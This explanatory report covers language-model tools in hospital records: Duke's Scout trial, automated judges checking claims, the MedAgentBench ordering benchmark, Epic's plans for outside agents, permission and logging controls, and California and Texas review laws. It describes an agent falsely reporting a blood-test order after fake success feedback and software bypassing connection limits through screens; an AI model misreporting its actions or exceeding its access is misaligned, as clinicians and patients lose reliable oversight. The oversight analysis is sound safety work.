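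Manual review of summaries from the earlier pilot found that errors mostly concerned the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, and the general plan of care. Only about 5% of users left feedback on answers, so complaints do not reliably measure how often such errors occurred.

In its training video, Stanford tells users to verify answers before relying on them for decisions. But the chat window launched without automatic citations to the exact place in the record, which made verification slow. Shah and colleagues planned to add these citations. They also warn that users may check less as they get used to the tool, and suggest monitoring how often users open the source documents. This would be a better measure of review than whether users click "accept", though a user can open a document without reading it.

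### Duke's randomised trial of Scout

Scout, Duke's system, fits the definition of an agent more closely. A main model plans the search, calls helper programs that look through notes, laboratory results and medications, and writes an answer with citations. If a clinician asks how a drug affected a patient's blood results, Scout can first look up when the patient was taking the drug and then search for results from those dates. Clicking a citation opens the passage or data point behind the claim.

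In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout in late 2025 with 20 staff from seven specialties. Each participant completed a realistic task, such as preparing information for a tumour board, for ten patients. They used Scout for five patients and the ordinary record for the other five, and the order of the two was randomized. Senior physicians scored the completed forms without knowing which had been prepared with Scout.

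| Outcome | Scout compared with the record alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 6.03 minutes instead of 9.67 (37.6% less) | 31% to 44% less |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 24.07 instead of 32.81 | 5.46 to 12.02 lower |
| Accuracy (0 to 10) | 0.20 higher | 0.20 lower to 0.61 higher |
| Completeness (0 to 10) | 0.84 higher | 0.44 to 1.24 higher |
| Relevance (0 to 10) | 0.05 higher | 0.33 lower to 0.43 higher |

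The trial avoided two weaknesses of the Mayo message study. Gao and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of at most half a point in quality, and all three intervals rule out a larger one. They also told participants to verify their work and measured time from start to finish, including writing the prompt and waiting for the answer. The time saved therefore already accounts for whatever checking the participants did.

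The trial did not record how thoroughly they checked, and its quality scores are averages, which can hide a rare dangerous mistake. Each specialty had a single evaluator, the physician who had designed its task and selected its charts. That physician knew the patients well, but nobody tested whether a second evaluator would have agreed.

Participants rated their own performance 4.80 points lower on a 100-point scale when they used Scout, although the evaluators found no loss of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves. By contrast, the physicians in the Biro simulation trusted faulty drafts. Some doubt is probably useful for people who now check facts instead of finding them.

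### What the automated judge got wrong

Duke also had GPT-4.1 check Scout's work. The judge broke each of 70 outputs into separate claims and compared each claim with the chart. It reported 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. The researchers then checked every claim in five of the outputs by hand:

| | Human: supported | Human: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsupported | 11 | 6 |
| Judge: supported | 170 | 0 |

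Eleven of the judge's 17 flags were wrong. In some cases it missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly, or flagged reasonable paraphrases as errors. Of the six claims that did lack support, two were true but missing the right citation. The other problems included outdated information that a newer note contradicted.

The same judge can therefore help select claims for human review even if its estimate of the error rate is inaccurate. It flagged 17 of Scout's 187 claims as errors (9.1%), while the human reviewers found six (3.2%). A person who read only the flagged claims would have found all six errors and skipped 91% of the claims. Automatically deleting the flagged claims would have removed 11 supported statements, which could have included an allergy.

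The perfect recall was measured on only six errors. A judge that catches 61% of errors would catch all six about one time in 20. The five outputs also contained a third of all the flags from the 70 outputs, so they were not typical.

Stanford's 2.33 unsupported claims per summary came from a similar procedure. If its judge raised false alarms as often as Duke's, the true figure would be about 0.8. The two hospitals used different judges on different systems, so this only roughly indicates how far off such a number could be. Neither number measures omissions well, because the procedure starts from the claims in a summary.

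By contrast, the models that graded the Mayo replies were too lenient. They rated whole replies, while Duke's judge looked for evidence for one claim at a time, which is a narrower task and easier to check. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends first testing such judges in "silent mode", on real cases but without showing anyone the results, and then using them to pick out cases for clinicians. As with the agreed recurrence labels, people should also check a sample of the claims the judge passes.

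### A dose error caught before use

Duke opened Scout to 8,306 physicians, advanced practice providers and other eligible practitioners in July 2026, after training that took about 11 minutes. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, count 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. Most users wanted summaries or facts from the chart. Requests for a clinical document or note made up 14.5% of tasks, and requests for a message to a patient or an outside party made up 0.8%. Scout returns the text to the user and does not send it.

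Users can save a prompt for reuse, and Duke requires more testing as more people use it. A prompt for one person needs no testing beyond that person's own review of each answer. To share it with up to about five people, the local team must test it on at least five patients and get a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. For up to 20 people, the team must evaluate 30 runs. A prompt needs central approval before it is available to everyone, and automated checks then monitor it continuously.

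Matching the amount of testing to the number of users makes sense, but the first test is weak. With only five patients, a prompt must pass on all five to score above 85%, and one that fails one time in five would still do so about a third of the time. Of the 752 saved prompts in use by August 2026, two had central approval, so almost all the protection still came from users checking individual answers.

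In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke changed the prompt to instruct the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses. It later extended the rule to all of Scout.

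Yeh and colleagues report that no affected summary entered a patient's chart. The choice of reviewer matters, because a general check for fluent, sensible text would have passed the summaries. Because the system was shared, one group of clinicians found the fault and the correction then protected everyone. But other staff were already using Scout on real charts that spring, and they got the correction last.

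### An agent that orders potassium

To place an order, an agent has to find the right answer and also send the record system a valid instruction. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a simulated record system with de-identified data on 100 real patients. Two physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories. Five of the categories can require the agent to enter something in the record, such as a measurement, a referral or a drug order.

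One kind of task involves replacing potassium, a mineral that the heart needs to beat regularly. Suppose the instruction is to check a patient's latest potassium level, order 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 below 3.5, and book a blood test for the next morning. (The numbers here are for illustration.) A correct run has five steps:

1. The agent requests the patient's potassium results.
2. It picks the most recent one, which is 3.2.
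3. It calculates that 3.2 is 0.3 below the limit and requires 30 units.
4. It sends a drug order with the right patient, drug code, dose, unit and route.
5. It sends a separate order for the blood test and ends the task.

The agent could make a mistake at any step. It might use last week's result, calculate correctly but put the wrong unit in the order, or leave out the blood test. If the latest result were 3.8, the agent should order nothing, and ordering potassium anyway could harm the patient.

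When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. A second version with better instructions and tools reached 91% with GPT-4.1. *Cura 1T*, a July 2026 report on a healthcare model, gives 94.0% for the released model, 93.7% for the best general model it was compared with, and 97.3% for a version trained specifically for this benchmark.

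Those last scores are not directly comparable with the first ones, because the Cura developers ran the test differently. They also trained the model on artificial examples of the same kinds of orders, and part of its improvement came from fixing a fault in their test setup. Still, current models can do most of these tasks. The remaining failures matter more than wrong answers in a quiz would. At 94%, an agent that handled 1,000 such tasks would get 60 wrong, and the score doesn't distinguish a missing field from a dangerous dose.

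The original benchmark also never carries out the orders. It checks that an order is in a readable format, returns a success message to the agent, and leaves the record unchanged. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Patient, Different Order* that a real record server would have rejected some of the orders that the benchmark had confirmed. In a hospital, an agent given such false feedback would report that it had ordered a blood test when no order existed.

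Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran 50 of the tasks five times each with identical inputs. The agent used Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, at a setting that allows some randomness. It placed orders in 43 of the tasks in at least one of the five runs, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others, and in 28 the value, dose or substance changed.

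Reducing the randomness to almost nothing made the orders more consistent, but they still differed in 11 of 21 tasks. Both models in the study were small and usually failed the tasks, so these rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the method is worth copying. An agent that succeeds in one test run may place a different order next time, so a hospital that requires approval should require it for each order, not just for the agent.

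*PhysicianBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, fixes the problem of imaginary orders by saving what the agent writes in a simulated record. The agent can create drug orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists. They are also longer and require the agent to combine many steps, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

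### Epic opens to outside agents

Epic already offers many features based on language models. Besides draft replies, Shah and colleagues list tools that summarise notes, write discharge summaries and queue orders based on a conversation with the patient. A queued order that waits for a clinician's signature is at the second level of write access, like an unsent draft. If the clinician signs a whole list of these orders with one click, the review may be no better than for the faulty drafts in the Biro simulation.

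The next step is to connect Epic with agents from other companies. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports on a November 2026 discussion with two Epic executives. Epic plans to support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to reach outside data and tools, so that agents hospitals build in Epic can use other applications and outside agents can connect to Epic. From March 2027, developers should also be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's online showroom.

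MCP does not determine how much write access an agent has. The same kind of connection could let an agent read a medication list, save an unsigned order or send a message. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, did not say which functions the incoming connections would offer. With the outgoing connections, an agent might be limited to drafts inside Epic but free to act in another application, such as a scheduling system.

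Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, said that patients and health systems decide which applications connect to their information, and that Epic can't be "the gatekeepers of every application". If so, each hospital will have to set its own limits on what an outside agent may do. Large hospitals like Stanford and Duke have teams that can test how an agent behaves, but a small hospital may have to rely on the vendor's description.

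Another speaker, the consultant Brendan Keeler, pointed out that software can also operate a record system through its screens, as a person would, which bypasses limits on the official connections and sometimes gives it access to more functions. An agent using a nurse's login could do anything the nurse can do, and the record might attribute its entries to the nurse.

### Controls on what an agent can write

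An instruction in a prompt, such as "never send a message without approval", is a weak safeguard because the model might not follow it. A hospital gets a firmer limit by not giving the agent a function for the action at all, as with RadOnc-GPT, which could only read patient data. If an agent has to write to the record, the hospital could provide a function that saves an unsigned potassium order but none that signs it. The function could also reject doses above a set limit, whatever reasons the agent gives.

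An agent's permissions have to limit which patients' records it can see as well as which functions it can use. Before Duke opened Scout to everyone, its security team found that the standalone version relied on Epic to restrict which records a user could see and did not enforce those limits itself. In Stanford's chat window, the user's login determines the limits. An automation that runs overnight has no logged-in user, so it needs its own account with access only to the data its task requires.

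Duke logs every Scout task with the user, the patient, the answer and the citations. If a saved prompt turns out to be faulty, Duke can find who used it. For an agent that writes to the record, the log should also contain each change, who approved it, the model version and the server's actual response. It should include searches that returned nothing, because citations show only what the agent found. If the agent reported no allergies after a failed search, a reviewer could see the failure only in the log.

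How far a hospital can reverse a mistake depends on what the agent did. Staff can cancel a potassium order until a nurse gives the drug, but they can't take back a message that the patient has read. To undo an error, staff therefore have to find out who acted on it as well as restore the old text in the record.

### When a model reads another model's mistake

The dose error at Duke could have spread to later summaries. If a physician had signed the discharge summary with the wrong total, a model preparing a new summary at the patient's next visit might have repeated that total and cited the old summary. A clinician who clicked on the citation would have found a signed document with the same number.

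An automated judge would probably have approved it too. The judges at Stanford and Duke test whether the chart supports a claim, so a claim that repeats a mistake in the chart counts as supported. Copying the mistake from note to note makes this worse, because two notes with the same wrong dose look like independent sources.

Even infrequent errors can accumulate when each new summary builds on the last one. If 2% of summaries add a new error and nobody corrects old ones, about 10% of patients will have at least one error in their summary after five rounds (1 − 0.98⁵). Prescriptions and laboratory results in real charts could reveal a mistake, but only if the model or the reviewer checks them.

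Hospitals can make that more likely by marking model-written text and keeping the mark when somebody copies the text into another note. The mark should remain after a clinician signs the note, since a signature doesn't prove the clinician checked every number. Software can then give more weight to the original prescription than to a summary of it, and treat several copies of a statement as one source.

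A log of citations would also help with corrections. If staff discover a wrong dose in a note, they could look up every later answer that cited the note and warn the people who received those answers. This works only within the hospital's own system. More than half of the ChatEHR sessions drew on records from other institutions, and a hospital that has imported a faulty summary may never learn that the original was corrected.

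## What the law requires of reviewers and what patients are told: California and Texas

In California, a hospital can send an AI-drafted message without telling the patient that AI was used if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it. The law does not define how thorough the review must be. In Texas, clinicians who use AI for diagnosis must review its output and tell their patients that they use it. For the review, Texas law refers to the state medical board's standards for records.

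### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025. It applies to hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*, requires each message to include clear instructions for contacting a person and a notice that AI generated the message. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay on screen throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments, billing and other administrative matters are exempt from both requirements.

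Neither requirement applies if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". A clinician has to open and send each of Epic's drafts, so most of them can reach patients in California without a notice. Review by a nurse qualifies, even if the nurse could not have answered the question alone, but review by an unlicensed assistant does not. Under AB 3030, review by the Mayo Clinic's nurses would have removed the need for a notice even on replies to messages they would have passed on. Other laws still limit the advice a nurse may give.

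California enforces AB 3030 against hospitals and clinics through its licensing rules. The Medical Board of California or the Osteopathic Medical Board of California handles violations by physicians.

### A five-second review

Suppose a physician sends a draft five seconds after opening it, and the message carries no notice. At 175 words a minute, the reading speed in the Mayo estimate, a person reads about 15 words in five seconds. The replies that Groningen's clinicians based on drafts had 54 words, which would take about 19 seconds to read. If the physician had not seen the draft before, they can't have read all of it, and the exemption should not apply.

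Proving this would be difficult. The main evidence would be the hospital's own logs, and some systems record only how long the draft was open the last time. The physician might have read it an hour earlier and reopened it only to send it. The patient is also unlikely to complain, because without a notice they have no reason to suspect that AI wrote the message.

A physician may read every word of a 15-word draft without reviewing it. AB 3030 defines eight terms, including "clinic" and "physician's office", but not "reviewed". It sets no minimum time and does not require the reviewer to open the chart or record what they checked. A review that misses an error still counts, so the physicians in the Biro simulation could have sent their faulty replies in California without a notice.

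Physicians who use AI also separately owe their patients the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of "reasonably careful and prudent physicians" in similar circumstances, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a newer bill. To prescribe a drug, they also need an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason. If a physician in San Diego had approved the draft that offered a 1.75 mg dose because the pharmacy had it in stock, reading the draft would not have satisfied these prescribing requirements.

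The standard of care is therefore stricter than AB 3030, but it usually becomes an issue only after something has gone wrong. It is also little help to a hospital deciding how long a nurse should spend on each draft. The Board mentions recommendations on AI that the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted in 2024, but the Board's own analysis lists no steps for checking a message.

### What changes in California in 2027

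California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices will have to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. The final text (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026) also prohibits them from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence.

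The prohibition closes an apparent gap in AB 3030, which on its own would let a hospital send unreviewed medical advice if it included the notice. The Medical Board already held that AI may not practise medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients. From January, a hospital whose agent sends treatment advice without a clinician's approval would probably also break AB 1979. Automated reminders and notices that a record has changed remain legal because they do not involve professional judgment.

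AB 1979 covers AI that produces a recommendation or analysis to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A draft telling a patient that new bleeding can wait until the next appointment seems to fit this definition, but a draft that reschedules the appointment does not. A recurrence label that only researchers use probably doesn't fit either, but it could if a clinic used it to decide whom to call back.

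The signed law is weaker on review than the April version of the bill. That version would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment when reviewing and approving" such a decision. According to an earlier *Legislative Analysis* (2026) by the Medical Board of California, this covered patient education and other communication requiring clinical expertise, and each violation could have cost up to $2,500. The physician who spent five seconds on review would arguably have broken the April rule by not exercising any judgment, whereas the final law requires only that the physician be able to exercise it.

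That ability could still matter in practice. A regulator could argue that a hospital had not taken reasonable steps if it expected nurses to clear 100 drafts an hour or disciplined them for discarding drafts. The bill's author, Mia Bonta, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a biased model, and concluded that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The Board lists Epic among the bill's opponents.

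Newsom signed a second law, SB 503, which requires developers and hospitals to look for and reduce biased effects of such software. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that developers will also have to document how they evaluated a system, its limitations, and how hospitals should monitor it. The law firm notes that developers have generally been unwilling to share this information. The documentation could help a hospital train its reviewers, for example by showing them which kinds of message the developer never tested.

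Neither law changes AB 3030's exemption.

### Texas requires review and disclosure

Texas's SB 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, under certain conditions. One condition is that they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also disclose their use of AI to patients, and the final text of that section makes no exception for output that a clinician has reviewed.

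A second law, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, when they first provide care, providers must tell patients clearly and conspicuously about AI used in services related to diagnosis or treatment, with limited exceptions for emergencies.

| | California (AB 3030) | Texas (SB 1188 and HB 149) |
|---|---|---|
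| What the law covers | AI-generated messages about a patient's health | AI used in diagnosis or treatment |
| Must a clinician review the output? | No, but review removes the need for a notice | Yes, for records created with AI |
| Where the patient learns about AI | In the message itself | In a disclosure when care begins |
| Does review remove the duty to tell the patient? | Yes | No |

Texas patients are therefore more likely to learn that their clinic uses AI, but they may not know which messages it drafted. Someone could read a disclosure at a first appointment and, two years later, receive an AI-drafted reply that isn't labeled as one. A California notice applies to a specific message, but patients get it only when no licensed person has reviewed that message.

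Whether the Texas laws cover a draft depends on its content. A draft that interprets a symptom or recommends a drug probably counts as diagnosis or treatment, while one that confirms an appointment probably doesn't.

Texas lawmakers also softened their wording on review. As introduced, the bill would have required practitioners to check all information from the AI "to ensure the accuracy of the information for that patient" before entering it in the record. A later House analysis still describes a review to ensure that the data is "accurate and properly managed". The final law refers instead to the medical board's standards. The original requirement was demanding because a practitioner who approved a wrong dose would have failed to meet it, however long they had spent on the review. Practitioners may find it easier to follow records standards, but they can also more easily miss an error while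 doing so.

TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* states that violations of SB 1188 can lead to fines and, for repeat offenders, the suspension or loss of a licence.

### Who answers for a reviewed message

If a draft treats urinary retention as a routine side effect, a nurse sends it, and the patient's bladder is damaged, the patient could sue the nurse, the hospital that chose the tool and the company that developed it. California prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. But the developer could still blame the nurse for not correcting the draft before sending it.

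AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed on the same day he signed AB 1979, would have barred developers and hospitals from claiming that a clinician's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends their own liability (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026). They could still have argued that the clinician shared the blame or that they themselves had taken reasonable precautions.

Because of the veto, defendants can still argue that the nurse's mistake ends their liability, although a court may not accept this. Courts are generally less willing to treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if it was foreseeable, and the experiments with faulty drafts make this one easy to foresee. A hospital that has measured how often its reviewers miss errors would find it especially hard to claim that it expected them to catch everything. That could discourage hospitals from measuring the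 rate, and patients would be less safe without that measurement.

The bill would also have prohibited employers from punishing clinicians solely for overriding the software or for relying on it. Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards. The bill stated that the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, but the question would have been hard to avoid if an employer claimed that it had dismissed a nurse for bad care, not for rejecting a draft. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that Newsom's veto message did not discuss the liability provision.

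A spokesman for the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, told Capitol Weekly in *AB 2575 rage against the machine* that the bill would protect clinicians even when their override harmed a patient. Under the version that reached the governor, clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care and could still face malpractice suits and professional discipline.

Reviewers in California therefore remain responsible for what they send, but they lack the protection AB 2575 would have given them for slowing down or rejecting drafts.

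### The FDA's test of independent review

Federal rules are mainly about how the software is designed. Some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in non-binding guidance dated 29 January:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
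2. It works with medical information, such as laboratory results or radiology reports.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review independently the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's inputs, method and test results in plain language. The output should also alert the user to missing or unexpected data, which for an agent would include a failed search.

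The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a product can meet it even if they never look at the evidence. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not clarified which decisions are time-critical.

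A developer may intend its message-drafting tool for routine questions, but patients with blood clots use the same in-basket. A feature that detected emergencies and told staff to act at once would probably count as time-critical, and the FDA could regulate it as a device. That feature might then face stricter rules than the drafting tool, even though it guards against the tool's most dangerous errors.

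The third criterion may be even harder for drafts to meet, because a draft usually proposes a single answer, and software that gives a specific treatment instruction fails the criterion. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. But if a draft recommends ibuprofen when several treatments would be reasonable, the exemption may not cover the software. Software that gives medical recommendations directly to patients is a device, so an agent that sent treatment advice on its own would be one too, even if the FDA chose not to enforce every requirement.

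Outcome labels used only for research are probably outside the guidance because they do not support decisions about an individual's care. The same labels would look much more like a diagnosis if a hospital used them to recall patients for treatment. RadOnc-GPT should meet the first criterion, since it reads written radiology reports and not the scans.

### What patients prefer

In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the Duke health system's patient advisory committee to rate replies to patient messages. HealthDay (2025) reports that 1,455 of the 2,511 people surveyed (58%) responded. The researchers varied who had written the reply, what respondents learned about the author, and how serious the topic was.

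Respondents mildly preferred the replies written by AI. They were more satisfied with them, found them more useful and felt more cared for, according to Medical Economics (2025). They were slightly less satisfied when told that the author was AI rather than a human. But HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell* reports that more than 75% were satisfied whatever they were told about the author.

Satisfaction did not differ between replies labelled as human-written and unlabelled replies. Cavalier and colleagues suggest people may assume a human author unless they learn otherwise. If so, patients in California who receive a reviewed draft without a notice will usually believe their clinician wrote it.

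The preference for AI replies may partly reflect their length. Digital Health Insights describes another study in which physicians' replies averaged 254 characters and AI replies averaged 1,470. Among the physicians' replies, longer ones received higher satisfaction ratings. The Duke respondents may also be more interested in health care than most patients. Patients can be satisfied with a kind, detailed reply even when it is wrong.

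### Whether a reviewed message should carry a notice

One argument against a notice is that a clinician who approves a draft takes responsibility for it as their own advice, much as they would if a nurse had drafted it. Patients also do not expect a list of everyone who worked on a reply. A notice might make some patients distrust good advice, and if it appeared on every message, most people would soon stop reading it.

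Labelling replies as AI-generated could also mislead patients about who wrote them. At Groningen, more than half of the replies that clinicians started from a draft kept very little of it. California's exemption avoids this problem and gives hospitals an incentive to have a clinician check each message, but it also gives them an incentive to count a quick click as a review.

Cavalier and colleagues argue for disclosure despite the slight loss of satisfaction, because patients have a right to know how their care works. Disclosure may also help catch errors, since patients know things that are not in the chart and may be quicker to question advice that doesn't fit their symptoms if they know AI drafted it. The Duke study did not test this, and hospitals should not rely on sick patients to catch what clinicians miss.

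The evidence favours telling patients, because the measured downside is small and many of them would probably hold a false belief if they weren't told. For heavily edited replies, hospitals can add the notice only when a substantial part of the draft remains, which software can check before the message is sent. The notice should state that AI drafted the message and name the clinician who approved it. Hospitals should also keep the instructions for reaching a person, even though AB 3030 lets them drop these after a review, because a patient who doubts a reply needs to know whom to call.
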